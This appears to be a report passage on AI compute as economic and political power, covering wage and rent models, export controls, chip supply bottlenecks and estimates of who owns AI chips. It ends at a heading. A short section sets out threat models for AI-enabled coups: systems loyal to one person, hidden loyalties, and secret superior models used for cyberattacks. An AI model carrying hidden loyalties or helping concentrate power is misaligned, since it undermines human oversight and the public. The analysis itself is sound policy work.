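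The rent might never return to $2.74 in an economy with AGI. Restrepo shows that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI, because workers could always form a separate zone and produce as they did before. If the average worker earned $40 and replacing them took five chips, the rent would have to settle at $8 or more. But this argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A separate zone would also need land and energy, and the AI economy could outbid it for both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Workers today already benefit from partial automation and could still lose from full automation, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

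Growth in chips alone would probably not make labour's share collapse within months. About 3.5 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year. If an hour of human work takes five chip-hours to replace, their labour is equivalent to 35 trillion chip-hours a year. The 20 million H100e sold by late 2025 could supply about 0.18 trillion a year, or half a percent of the combined total. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about four and a half years to match human labour. Better software could shorten that time considerably. If AI workers became a thousand times more efficient, the same 20 million H100e would supply 83 percent of the combined total. These estimates leave out the robots that physical work would need, so they overstate how fast the whole economy could change.

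### The assumptions that carry the result

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace any human work, including therapy and medical care, where he thinks sheer quantity could make up for the missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this holds for professional sport, whose value depends on people doing it. They also show that this exception matters little, because the economy can grow without limit as long as AI can do a sufficient set of tasks.

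Unlimited growth in compute is a stronger assumption. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have improved much faster than that so far, though they face the same physical limits. If AI stayed more expensive than people at many tasks, growth in compute might stall before employers automated those tasks. One of their examples, the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, is out of date. In late 2025 the best AI score was 16 percent, against a human average of 62, and they suggested that passing people might take many orders of magnitude more compute. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to the test's maker, ARC Prize.

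The model also has constant returns to labour and compute together, so doubling both doubles output. If minerals or land ran short, their owners would take part of the income that Restrepo assigns to compute.

In Restrepo's model, algorithms eventually reach a final level of efficiency, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. When AI also does scientific work, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 2 and compute growing 30 percent a year, output would grow 45 percent a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not explosive. Restrepo finds that society should give science a larger share of its chips during the transition than in the long run.

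Finally, in Restrepo's model every chip earns what it adds to output, and no owner can set the price. The result therefore describes compute's share of income, not how concentrated that income is. If pension funds owned the chips on behalf of the whole population, most income could go to compute and still be widely spread. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, although those companies have many shareholders. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is divided, and people might then no longer be paid what their work adds. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land.

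### Replacing officials and soldiers

Rulers depend on the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can leak, delay or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do their jobs would weaken this check. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or the civil service later adopted. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

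How much compute a ruler would need to replace a civil service is very uncertain. Epoch AI's count of digital workers implies about 140,000 H100e for two million officials, roughly an eighth of OpenAI's total of 1.1 million in the same calculation. If replacing each official took five chips, the total would be 10 million, half the world's stock in late 2025. If the lower figure is closer, many governments could get enough chips, and the harder part would be giving AI systems the officials' authority without being stopped. Replacing soldiers would take weapons and robots as well as compute.

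A large fleet of chips matters more for gaining sole access to superior AI. A developer with far more chips than its rivals could pull ahead in research and then use millions of copies of an unreleased model for cyberattacks or military planning. Governments and competitors with weaker models might not recognise what the developer was doing in time to respond.

AI could also make coups harder. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) notes that an AI army would need fewer people to cooperate with an order, but that software could enforce limits on the army's use more strictly than social norms do. It leaves open which effect would be stronger. Systems trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. In that case, whoever trained the systems and could change their instructions would matter more than whoever owned the chips.

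### A smaller tax and bargaining base

Ordinary people could lose influence without any coup. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies invest in people largely because people bring in taxes and profits and can affect who stays in power. If AI did nearly all the work, governments would get their revenue from AI and the companies that ran it. They would have less reason to pay for education, and a threat to strike would have little effect.

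Drago and Laine compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource rather than from taxing their citizens. Such states often raise ordinary people's living standards less than more diverse economies do, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone shares in the wealth but hardly anyone without capital can change anything.

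They also expect money to become more powerful because it could buy talent directly. Today a rich investor may struggle to find or hire an outstanding researcher, but anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of an equally able AI researcher. They doubt that politics would correct the imbalance, because past large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

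The argument explains incentives well but is weaker as a prediction. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its voters kept control of the revenue. Pensioners cannot strike and many pay little income tax, but governments court them because they vote. People who had lost their jobs to AI would also still have votes, and probably more time for politics. The danger seems greatest where elections are already weak, or where a government depends on a few companies for so much of its revenue that it cannot risk confronting them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a breakdown of democratic institutions through extreme economic concentration as a tail risk, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

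### The power to deny access

A government can stop sales of new chips to a rival, a cloud company can cut off a customer's access to the chips it rents, and a developer can withdraw its model. A rival that can't buy new chips falls behind over months and years, but the chips it already has keep running. A customer who loses a cloud account or a model immediately loses the AI workers that depend on it. In a takeoff lasting months, export controls imposed at the start might do little to a country that already had many chips, while suspending services could cripple one that rented everything.

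Smugglers also evade US export controls on chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. The controls still raised costs and left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had, but they did not shut China out of AI development.

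Just Security describes three choices for states that depend on AI from abroad. They can try to build everything at home, which only a handful could plausibly do; they can accept dependence; or they can reduce the risk through trusted partnerships and binding commitments. A state may also be able to retaliate. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that the United States is no longer the only power with economic chokepoints, since China's hold on rare earths put American industry under pressure. The threat to withhold compute is weaker against a country that can withhold something equally important.

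### Where the comparison with oil fails

The case for treating compute like oil rests partly on an example from the Second World War. According to IAPS, access to oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany, and over Japan after the American embargo of 1941.

But oil is spread across many countries, whereas advanced chips come from a supply chain that depends on very few firms at some stages. Gretzinger's *The Compute Bloc* argues that because oil had many holders, its politics came to involve markets, a cartel and treaties. Compute has fewer holders, which should make it easier to withhold. Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains* makes a similar contrast. Russia blunted European sanctions on its oil and gas after 2022 by finding other routes and selling to India, Turkey and China, whereas a buyer cut off from the most advanced chips has fewer alternative suppliers.

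An embargo on compute is also weaker than one on oil because a chip can work for years, while an army burns its oil and soon needs more. Better software makes the same chip more useful over time, but it can't add energy to a barrel of oil.

Countries that import oil store fuel to protect themselves against embargoes. Members of the International Energy Agency, founded after the 1973 oil crisis, must hold emergency stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Storing chips works less well, because newer designs soon outclass them. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A country would do better to keep its chips running and plan to switch them to essential work in an emergency.

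Oil also has to be shipped to its users, whereas a company in Brazil can use chips in Texas with only data crossing a border. The chips' owner can therefore sell access worldwide and later withdraw it without moving any hardware, which gives the owner a kind of leverage that oil exporters never had.

### Do more efficient algorithms spread the power?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and let anyone download its weights. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, and DeepSeek had estimated that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. Many people concluded that compute mattered much less than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. If capable models keep getting cheaper and their weights are free to download,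 owning a large stock of chips might bring little power.

DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research and experiments, which usually take most of a developer's research compute. More importantly, a good algorithm helps everyone who can use it. Suppose one developer has 2 million chips, another has 100,000, and each chip supports five AI workers. The larger developer has 10 million workers and the smaller one has 500,000. If a new method makes AI workers ten times as efficient, they have the equivalent of 100 million and 5 million, and the larger one still has 20 times as many.

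Efficiency gains could even increase the income of compute's owners. In Restrepo's formula, halving the compute needed for every task doubles A, the value of each chip, so total income from compute also doubles. Wages stay the same because each worker is equivalent to half as many chips, each worth twice as much. Rental prices have roughly fit this pattern. SemiAnalysis attributes part of their rise in early 2026 to soaring use of freely downloadable models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, because demand had outgrown the gains in efficiency.

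The objection does hold against the power to deny access. If a military project takes a million AI workers, the new method puts it within the smaller developer's reach for the first time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in training compute. At anything like that pace, an embargo can hold a rival below a fixed level of ability only for a while. Developers with large fleets keep their relative advantage, which matters in a contest between developers, but they lose exclusive use of any given capability.

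Diminishing returns could weaken even the relative advantage of having more compute. Thompson and colleagues stress that, with a given algorithm, each further increase in compute improves a model by less. If 20 times the compute produces a slightly better model and the job needs only one good answer, the smaller developer may do nearly as well. A large amount of compute is most useful for work that many copies of a model can do in parallel.

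### When model weights, energy, data or force matter more

Chips are of little use without a good model. During a takeoff, a developer that was months ahead could have AI workers that its rivals could not match with any amount of hardware. That power depends on keeping the model's weights secret, because someone who steals them can copy them almost for free. Running the copies still takes data centres, which can't be copied, so a thief with few chips could run only a few copies, while a hyperscaler or government with the same weights could run millions. A leak would therefore shift much of the developer's power to whoever has the most chips.

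This report counts energy as part of compute, and so does Restrepo when AI does physical work. Where power stations are the constraint, the electricity supplier can demand a larger share of the income from chips that would stand idle without its power. Similarly, if progress in medicine depends on data from clinical trials, hospitals and regulators could hold up an AI developer that has more chips than it can use.

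Armed force can override all of these, at least locally. Data centres are large, immobile and easy to find, and police or soldiers can enter them. Their owners need the state to protect them, enforce contracts and let them connect to the grid. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could become more powerful than its government just by owning chips.

Physical control has its limits too, because soldiers can shut down a data centre much more easily than they can run it. To run it, they would need the operator's staff and credentials, a supply of spare parts and a model to put on the chips. A developer could also delete its weights from the site and keep copies in another country. The state can therefore readily block the use of compute on its territory, but it would need cooperation from operators and developers to use that compute fully. Companies would find it harder to refuse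 if the law required them to cooperate, though one that the army and the tax authority both depended on could bargain over the terms.

### Owner, renter, model holder and state

The four kinds of control give different kinds of power:

| Party | Economic power | Political power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Collects rent, which rises in a shortage | Can choose customers and cut them off | Contracts, and the law where the chips stand |
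| Renter | Profits from AI workers at a price fixed in advance | Decides what work the chips do | The contract ends, or the owner breaks it |
| Holder of the model | Earns a premium while the model is better than others | Sets the model's loyalties and limits, and who may use it | Theft, imitation and lack of chips |
| Territorial state | Can tax the owner and the site | Can compel, inspect or shut down | Needs skilled operators, and may depend on the company |

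Who gains from a sudden shortage depends on the contracts. Suppose a developer rents a million H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each, and the market price then jumps to $8. The developer saves $5.65 per chip-hour, or about $49 billion over the year, while the owner earns the same as before. When the contract expires, the owner can charge the new price. In a takeoff lasting months, a long lease could be worth almost as much as ownership if the owner honours it. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute.

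Authority over compute can also be split between countries. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the host state can cut the power or seize the building, while the US government can order the company to stop serving a customer there. Either government can block some uses of the chips but can't easily decide alone how they are used.

Power is most concentrated where one party fills several roles. Google designs AI chips, owns a large fleet of them and trains its own frontier models, so it does not depend on a cloud provider that could raise prices or an outside developer that could withdraw its model. It is still subject to American law. A government and such a company working closely together would have the chips, the model and the legal authority to use force. That is a more plausible route to unchecked power than a company defying the state that protects its data centres.

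## How quickly could more chips be made, and who could hold up supply?

The world's AI compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, so more than half of it is less than a year old. If a takeoff lasted long enough for new chips to arrive, whoever controlled their supply could therefore matter as much as the owners of existing chips. Making and deploying chips involves several industries, and a few stages each depend on one to three companies.

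### Lithography and fabrication

To make a chip, a lithography machine uses light to print patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines this year. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027 and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

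ASML's planned output soon looked too low. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to exceed its planned increase for 2028, and that some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) estimated that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV machines in 2027 but needed about 45.

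ASML can speed up production when it has enough warning. Its chief executive told investors that this year's 65 machines would be over 50 percent more than last year's (*ASML Holding NV*, call transcript). But ASML depends on specialised suppliers, including Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for every EUV machine.

TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new generation of manufacturing technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years.

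Most of the extra capacity for the next two years is therefore already under construction. TSMC had nearly 20 factories in progress in October, according to the Chinese transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). TSMC expects new factories for its 3-nanometre process, which many current AI chips use, to start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and in Japan and again in Taiwan in 2028. It also expects capacity for its newest process, 2-nanometre, to more than double in 2027.

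Total capacity has grown much more slowly than this burst of building might suggest. TSMC told investors that its capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). The world's AI compute could still more than triple each year because each generation of chips did more and TSMC gave AI a growing share of its best capacity. TSMC has limited room to increase that share further. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, ordinary server processors and networking chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, giving this category all of TSMC's other capacity, including what now goes to phone chips, would expand it by less than half.

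AI chips also compete with one another for the same wafers. AI agents make heavy use of ordinary processors as well as GPUs, and Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of both. He treats customers' forecasts with some caution, joking that each one tells him the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". Some of the reported shortage probably comes from several companies each planning to win the same business.

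### Memory and packaging

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI judged to be perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM much faster than they can build factories, but HBM takes roughly three times the wafer area for each bit, so PCs and phones lose far more memory than AI gains. Scarcity has raised memory prices so much that TSMC's Wei told investors he was jealous of one memory company's 86 percent gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68 percent.

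The next stage, advanced packaging, joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC dominates it with a method called CoWoS. In July Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competing methods from other companies. This unusual admission from a market leader makes packaging the best-documented bottleneck of 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity in the third quarter, and that Nvidia and Apple took most of the capacity at all three.

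Packaging is easier to expand than fabrication. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's estimated packaging capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, rising to 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) gives an unconfirmed figure of at least 200,000 for 2027 and puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. Chip designers can send some of the work to other firms, such as Amkor and Intel. TSMC may also raise its packaging price by as much as 20 percent, according to a report that TSMC has not confirmed, covered in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

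### Design, servers and electricity

Nvidia sells about 90 percent of data centre GPUs, though that figure excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Designing a new chip takes about one and a half to two years, but making more of an existing chip requires no design work. Nvidia's influence over supply during a takeoff would therefore come mainly from the manufacturing capacity it had reserved and its choice of customers.

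Companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble the chips into servers, which takes weeks. Most of these firms are Taiwanese, but they have plants in several countries and can add production lines fairly quickly.

The finished servers need a building and a power supply. A large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, and a grid connection can take longer. Developers can shorten these waits by spending more. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, running much of the site on gas turbines. It is hard to do this at many sites at once, because turbines and transformers also have waiting lists.

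The International Energy Agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* lists slow grid connections and scarce power equipment among the limits on data centre growth, along with chip packaging and memory. In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, developers have proposed far more data centres than the grid can currently serve.

TSMC thinks chips are still scarcer than power overall. It sent staff to check power supplies and construction at American data centres, and concluded that demand would exceed chip supply even after allowing for delays and customers' finances. It expects the gap to be wider in 2027. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, and it gave this assessment as Asian chip shares were falling. But it is also spending more than $60 billion on capacity this year, and would lose a great deal if its customers lacked the data centres and power to run the chips.

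The bottleneck in chip production can shift within months. In July TSMC expected no bottleneck in its expansion plans, but in October its finance chief said supplies of manufacturing equipment were tight.

### What money and AI could speed up

| Stage | Main firms | Time needed | Quickest way to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Planned supply falls short through 2028 | Upgrades to installed machines |
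| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | About three months per wafer; three to five years for a new factory at full output | Moving wafers from phones to AI; better yields |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Months per batch; years for a new factory | Switching lines from ordinary memory |
| Packaging | TSMC, with Amkor and Intel as alternatives | Weeks per batch; at least seven to nine months for new equipment | Paying other firms to do it |
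| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others | One and a half to two years for a new chip | Making more of an existing design |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Weeks | More assembly lines |
| Data centre and power | Hyperscalers, developers, utilities | Months to several years | Existing buildings and on-site generators |

The fastest way for an AI company to buy more chips is to take manufacturing capacity from another customer. If it outbids a phone maker for wafers, it might receive more chips within half a year, whereas paying for a new factory means waiting years. TSMC is also converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process to 3-nanometre production, which avoids the wait for a new building.

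Capable AI could help with the parts of chipmaking that depend on thinking, such as designing chips, scheduling machines and finding the causes of defects. If fixing those defects raised the share of working chips on each wafer from 80 to 90 percent, a factory would produce 12.5 percent more working chips without any new machines.

AI could do much less to speed up the physical steps. A wafer passes through the factory's machines hundreds of times, and the full cycle takes about three months. Engineers can test some changes on part of the process in days or weeks, but testing a change on finished chips takes a full cycle. In a one-year takeoff, even a brilliant AI engineer could run only about four such tests in sequence, though it could run many in parallel. Pouring foundations and assembling EUV machines would stay slow until robots could do much more of the work, and somebody would have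 to manufacture those robots first.

### The stock and the flow

The stock is all the AI compute already installed, and the flow is what arrives in a given period. If the stock grows g-fold each year, then over t years it increases by:

g^t − 1

| Yearly growth of the stock | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6% | 19% | 41% | 100% |
| 2.6-fold | 8% | 27% | 61% | 160% |
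| 3-fold | 10% | 32% | 73% | 200% |

If the stock of AI chips triples each year, it grows by about 32 percent during a three-month takeoff and 200 percent during a one-year takeoff. Nearly all of the 32 percent would come from wafers that TSMC started before the takeoff, because a wafer spends about three months in the factory, and packaging, assembly and installation take perhaps two or three months more. Nobody could significantly increase the number of chips arriving during a three-month takeoff, but someone with enough money or legal authority could still change where they went.

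Over a full year, about 63 percent of the new chips would arrive after the sixth month, so manufacturers would have started most of them during the takeoff. But they would still be using factories and EUV machines ordered years earlier.

Tripling may be too optimistic for a takeoff that starts soon. For the stock of computing power to keep tripling, production has to triple too. If packaging capacity rises 54 percent, from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, each wafer would have to carry almost twice as much computing power as before. Newer chips are much faster, but part of the gain comes from making them bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

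A doubling or so of the chip stock in a year also seems easier to supply with electricity than a tripling. The 20 million H100e sold by late 2025 would have become about 50 million a year later if the stock grew 2.6-fold, and tripling that in another year would add 100 million. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, the new chips would draw around 83 gigawatts before cooling. The IEA projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which is only about 57 gigawatts of extra average demand over the whole period. The gap could be smaller than these figures suggest, because newer chips do more per watt and the IEA's projection could be too low.

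In either case, new chips would contribute little to a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson's threshold for such an explosion is a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year, which is nearly 17 doublings of effective compute. Tripling the stock of chips would add 1.6 doublings. The new chips would have a larger effect on who was ahead.

### Is it already settled who has the chips?

Some argue that policies on chip production won't matter much because factories and power stations take so long to build. Those begun now will mostly produce after 2028, so if a fast takeoff comes before then, the location of the chips is already settled. If AI develops slowly instead, chips and access to them will go to whoever can use them most profitably, and the countries that adopt AI best will gain more than those that make the hardware. On this view, trade restrictions raise the price of moving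 chips but don't stop them from moving.

The figures above support part of the argument, since a factory begun today would make little difference to a takeoff in 2027 and one begun during a takeoff would make none. But who receives the chips can still change long after the locations of the factories are fixed.

Consider a country with a tenth of the world's AI compute, which is roughly where Epoch AI's estimates put China at the end of 2025. If the world's stock triples in a year, the country's share at the end of a takeoff depends on how many of the new chips it gets:

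| Share of new chips received | Share of stock after 3 months | Share of stock after 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 19.6% | 36.7% |
| All | 31.6% | 70% |

In a three-month takeoff, the country's position can fairly be described as already settled, because doubling its share of new chips barely changes it. That description fits a one-year takeoff poorly, because getting a fifth of the new chips instead of none makes a fivefold difference to the country's position.

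The time before a takeoff starts matters even more than how long the takeoff lasts. If one began three years from now and the stock of chips only doubled each year until then, seven-eighths of the chips in use at the start would have been made after today. Who gets those chips depends on sales, contracts and laws over the next three years.

Specialists in chip policy made a similar objection, and added that some restrictions take effect faster than others. Losing access to AI chips affects a country's AI models within one to two years, since buyers normally need 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips and another 6 to 18 to develop a model with them. Losing access to manufacturing equipment takes several years to have an effect. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and the damage to its production was apparent by about 2023. The main proponent of the sceptical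 argument accepted much of this and conceded that export controls would probably matter, but still doubted that moving chip production would.

The critics also argued that chips would not necessarily go to the highest bidder. Developers want exclusive use of large, specially built clusters, which are hard to rent, and anyone who rents abroad risks losing access in a conflict.

Cheap electricity could also make up for a shortage of good chips, but only if the weaker chips themselves cost little. The sceptical argument is that chips a quarter as efficient can still compete at running models if power costs less than a quarter as much. But at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs about 12 cents an hour, or 4 percent of the $2.74 it rents for, so even free electricity would save very little. Cheap power helps a country more by letting it connect chips sooner than by making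 weak chips competitive.

The disagreement over China's own production is harder to resolve. The sceptic expects a decade of heavy state investment to narrow the gap, and thinks Chinese output could overwhelm Western production if takeoff comes after 2035. The critics point out that SMEE, a Chinese lithography-machine maker founded over 20 years ago, has almost no market share, and they expect China to lack EUV for at least five more years. Whichever side is right about the 2030s, the answer would not affect a takeoff in the next few years.

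### If one stage stopped

A war, blockade or major earthquake could halt chip production in Taiwan. Chips already installed elsewhere would keep running, so AI companies could continue to serve customers and do research, but they would lose most of their growth.

Suppose the halt removed 90 percent of new supply and the stock would otherwise have tripled in a year. If the chips already in transit, in warehouses and in assembly plants abroad could sustain normal deliveries for three months, the stock would grow by about 48 percent instead of 200 percent. If those chips were stuck in Taiwan as well, it would grow by only 20 percent. A three-month takeoff that began on the day of the halt might hardly be affected in the first case. In the second case, the stock would grow by 3 percent during the takeoff instead of 32 percent.

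TSMC's American factories would be a partial substitute at best for its factories in Taiwan. The second Arizona factory is expected to begin volume production only in late 2027. Chips must also be packaged before they can be used, and AsiaAI.FYI treats it as an open question how many of Arizona's wafers American plants can package and how many must still go to Taiwan.

The halt would raise the rent on every working chip and largely freeze each owner's share of the world's compute. Companies and countries that had expected to catch up by buying new hardware would be unable to. A country with its own production would increase its share, even if its chips were worse. China makes some AI chips without TSMC, so losing Taiwanese output would damage its relative position in AI less than its rivals', though a war over Taiwan would harm it enormously in other ways.

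Stoppages elsewhere would take effect at different speeds. If the three memory makers stopped, unfinished processors would pile up within weeks or months, depending on how much memory their customers had in stock. If ASML stopped delivering new machines, chip production would continue at its existing level, and the effect on growth would take a year or more to appear. ASML could disrupt production sooner by withdrawing engineers and spare parts, because machines this complex do not run for long without maintenance. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq.

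None of these companies could easily use that leverage for its own ends. ASML and the memory makers would be cutting off the customers who provide their revenue, and governments can overrule all of these companies. A government would have more reason than a company to stop supply. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each have authority over at least one stage that the others cannot replace within a year, so any of them could slow the growth of the stock of chips but would need the others to sustain it.

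## Who holds the world's AI compute, and how do sellers choose their buyers?

Governments could interrupt the supply of chips, but companies make most of the everyday decisions about who gets them. Chipmakers choose which orders to fill first, and buyers choose whether to use the chips themselves or rent them out. Renting is so common that a list of the largest owners is quite different from a list of the largest users.

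### From chip sales to a list of owners

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many have been sold by dividing chipmakers' reported revenue by average prices. It then converts the result to H100e and splits it among the buyers. It estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, with Nvidia supplying over 13 million of them.

Nvidia seldom discloses how much each customer buys, but it tells investors what share of its data centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI combines these statements with analysts' estimates for each company and checks some of the results against the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 or 8 percent to Oracle. It then adds the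 chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

On this basis, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, or five million H100e, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs. Meta had roughly a tenth. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, so a difference of a few percentage points is not very meaningful.

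"Owned" is a loose term here. Epoch AI counts a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's, even though outside investors may own part of the data centre and a lender may hold the whole site as collateral. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China.

Some of the 20 million H100e were not yet running. Chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, weeks or months before the chips start running. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. That supports the higher figure, although installation time doesn't include the time chips spend with assemblers.

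### Who uses the chips

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were operating worldwide.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
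| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its frontier lab and everything else. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this estimate than in the one for OpenAI.

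The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the operating total. Counting all the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers might add five percentage points. Epoch AI therefore judged that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That judgment depends partly on how quickly buyers installed their chips. If only 12 million H100e were operating, the same medians would be 51 percent of the total.

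Much of the rest goes to less visible uses, such as the large AI models that Meta and Google use to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. These systems are lucrative and need many chips. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own Gemini models. Additional compute goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable language models, image generators, robotics and biology.

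Epoch AI's ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the newer evidence is indirect. In May 2026, Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about four times as much compute by the end of the year, which would bring their combined total to nearly 12 million H100e. If the world total has reached about 50 million, their share of all chips sold would have risen from 15 to 23 percent. Spending also suggests rapid growth. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

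### How long could two developers outgrow the world?

Developers that use a small share of the world's chips can grow faster than chip production by taking over capacity from other users. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

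| Years | Share of the world's compute | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The two developers' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. In the fifth year they would have to take nearly all the new compute in the world, and in the sixth the formula puts their share above 100 percent. Their growth would have to slow before then, unless the world's compute grew faster. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to late 2026, they would reach 80 percent in a little over three years.

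After that, their growth would depend on total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips improve. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output.

The calculation also matters if a takeoff starts sooner. A developer with 11 percent of the operating chips could have nine times as much compute without anyone making another chip, but it would first have to persuade or outbid the companies that control the other 89 percent. Many of those companies have contracted their chips to someone else or use them profitably themselves.

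### Nvidia's choice of customers

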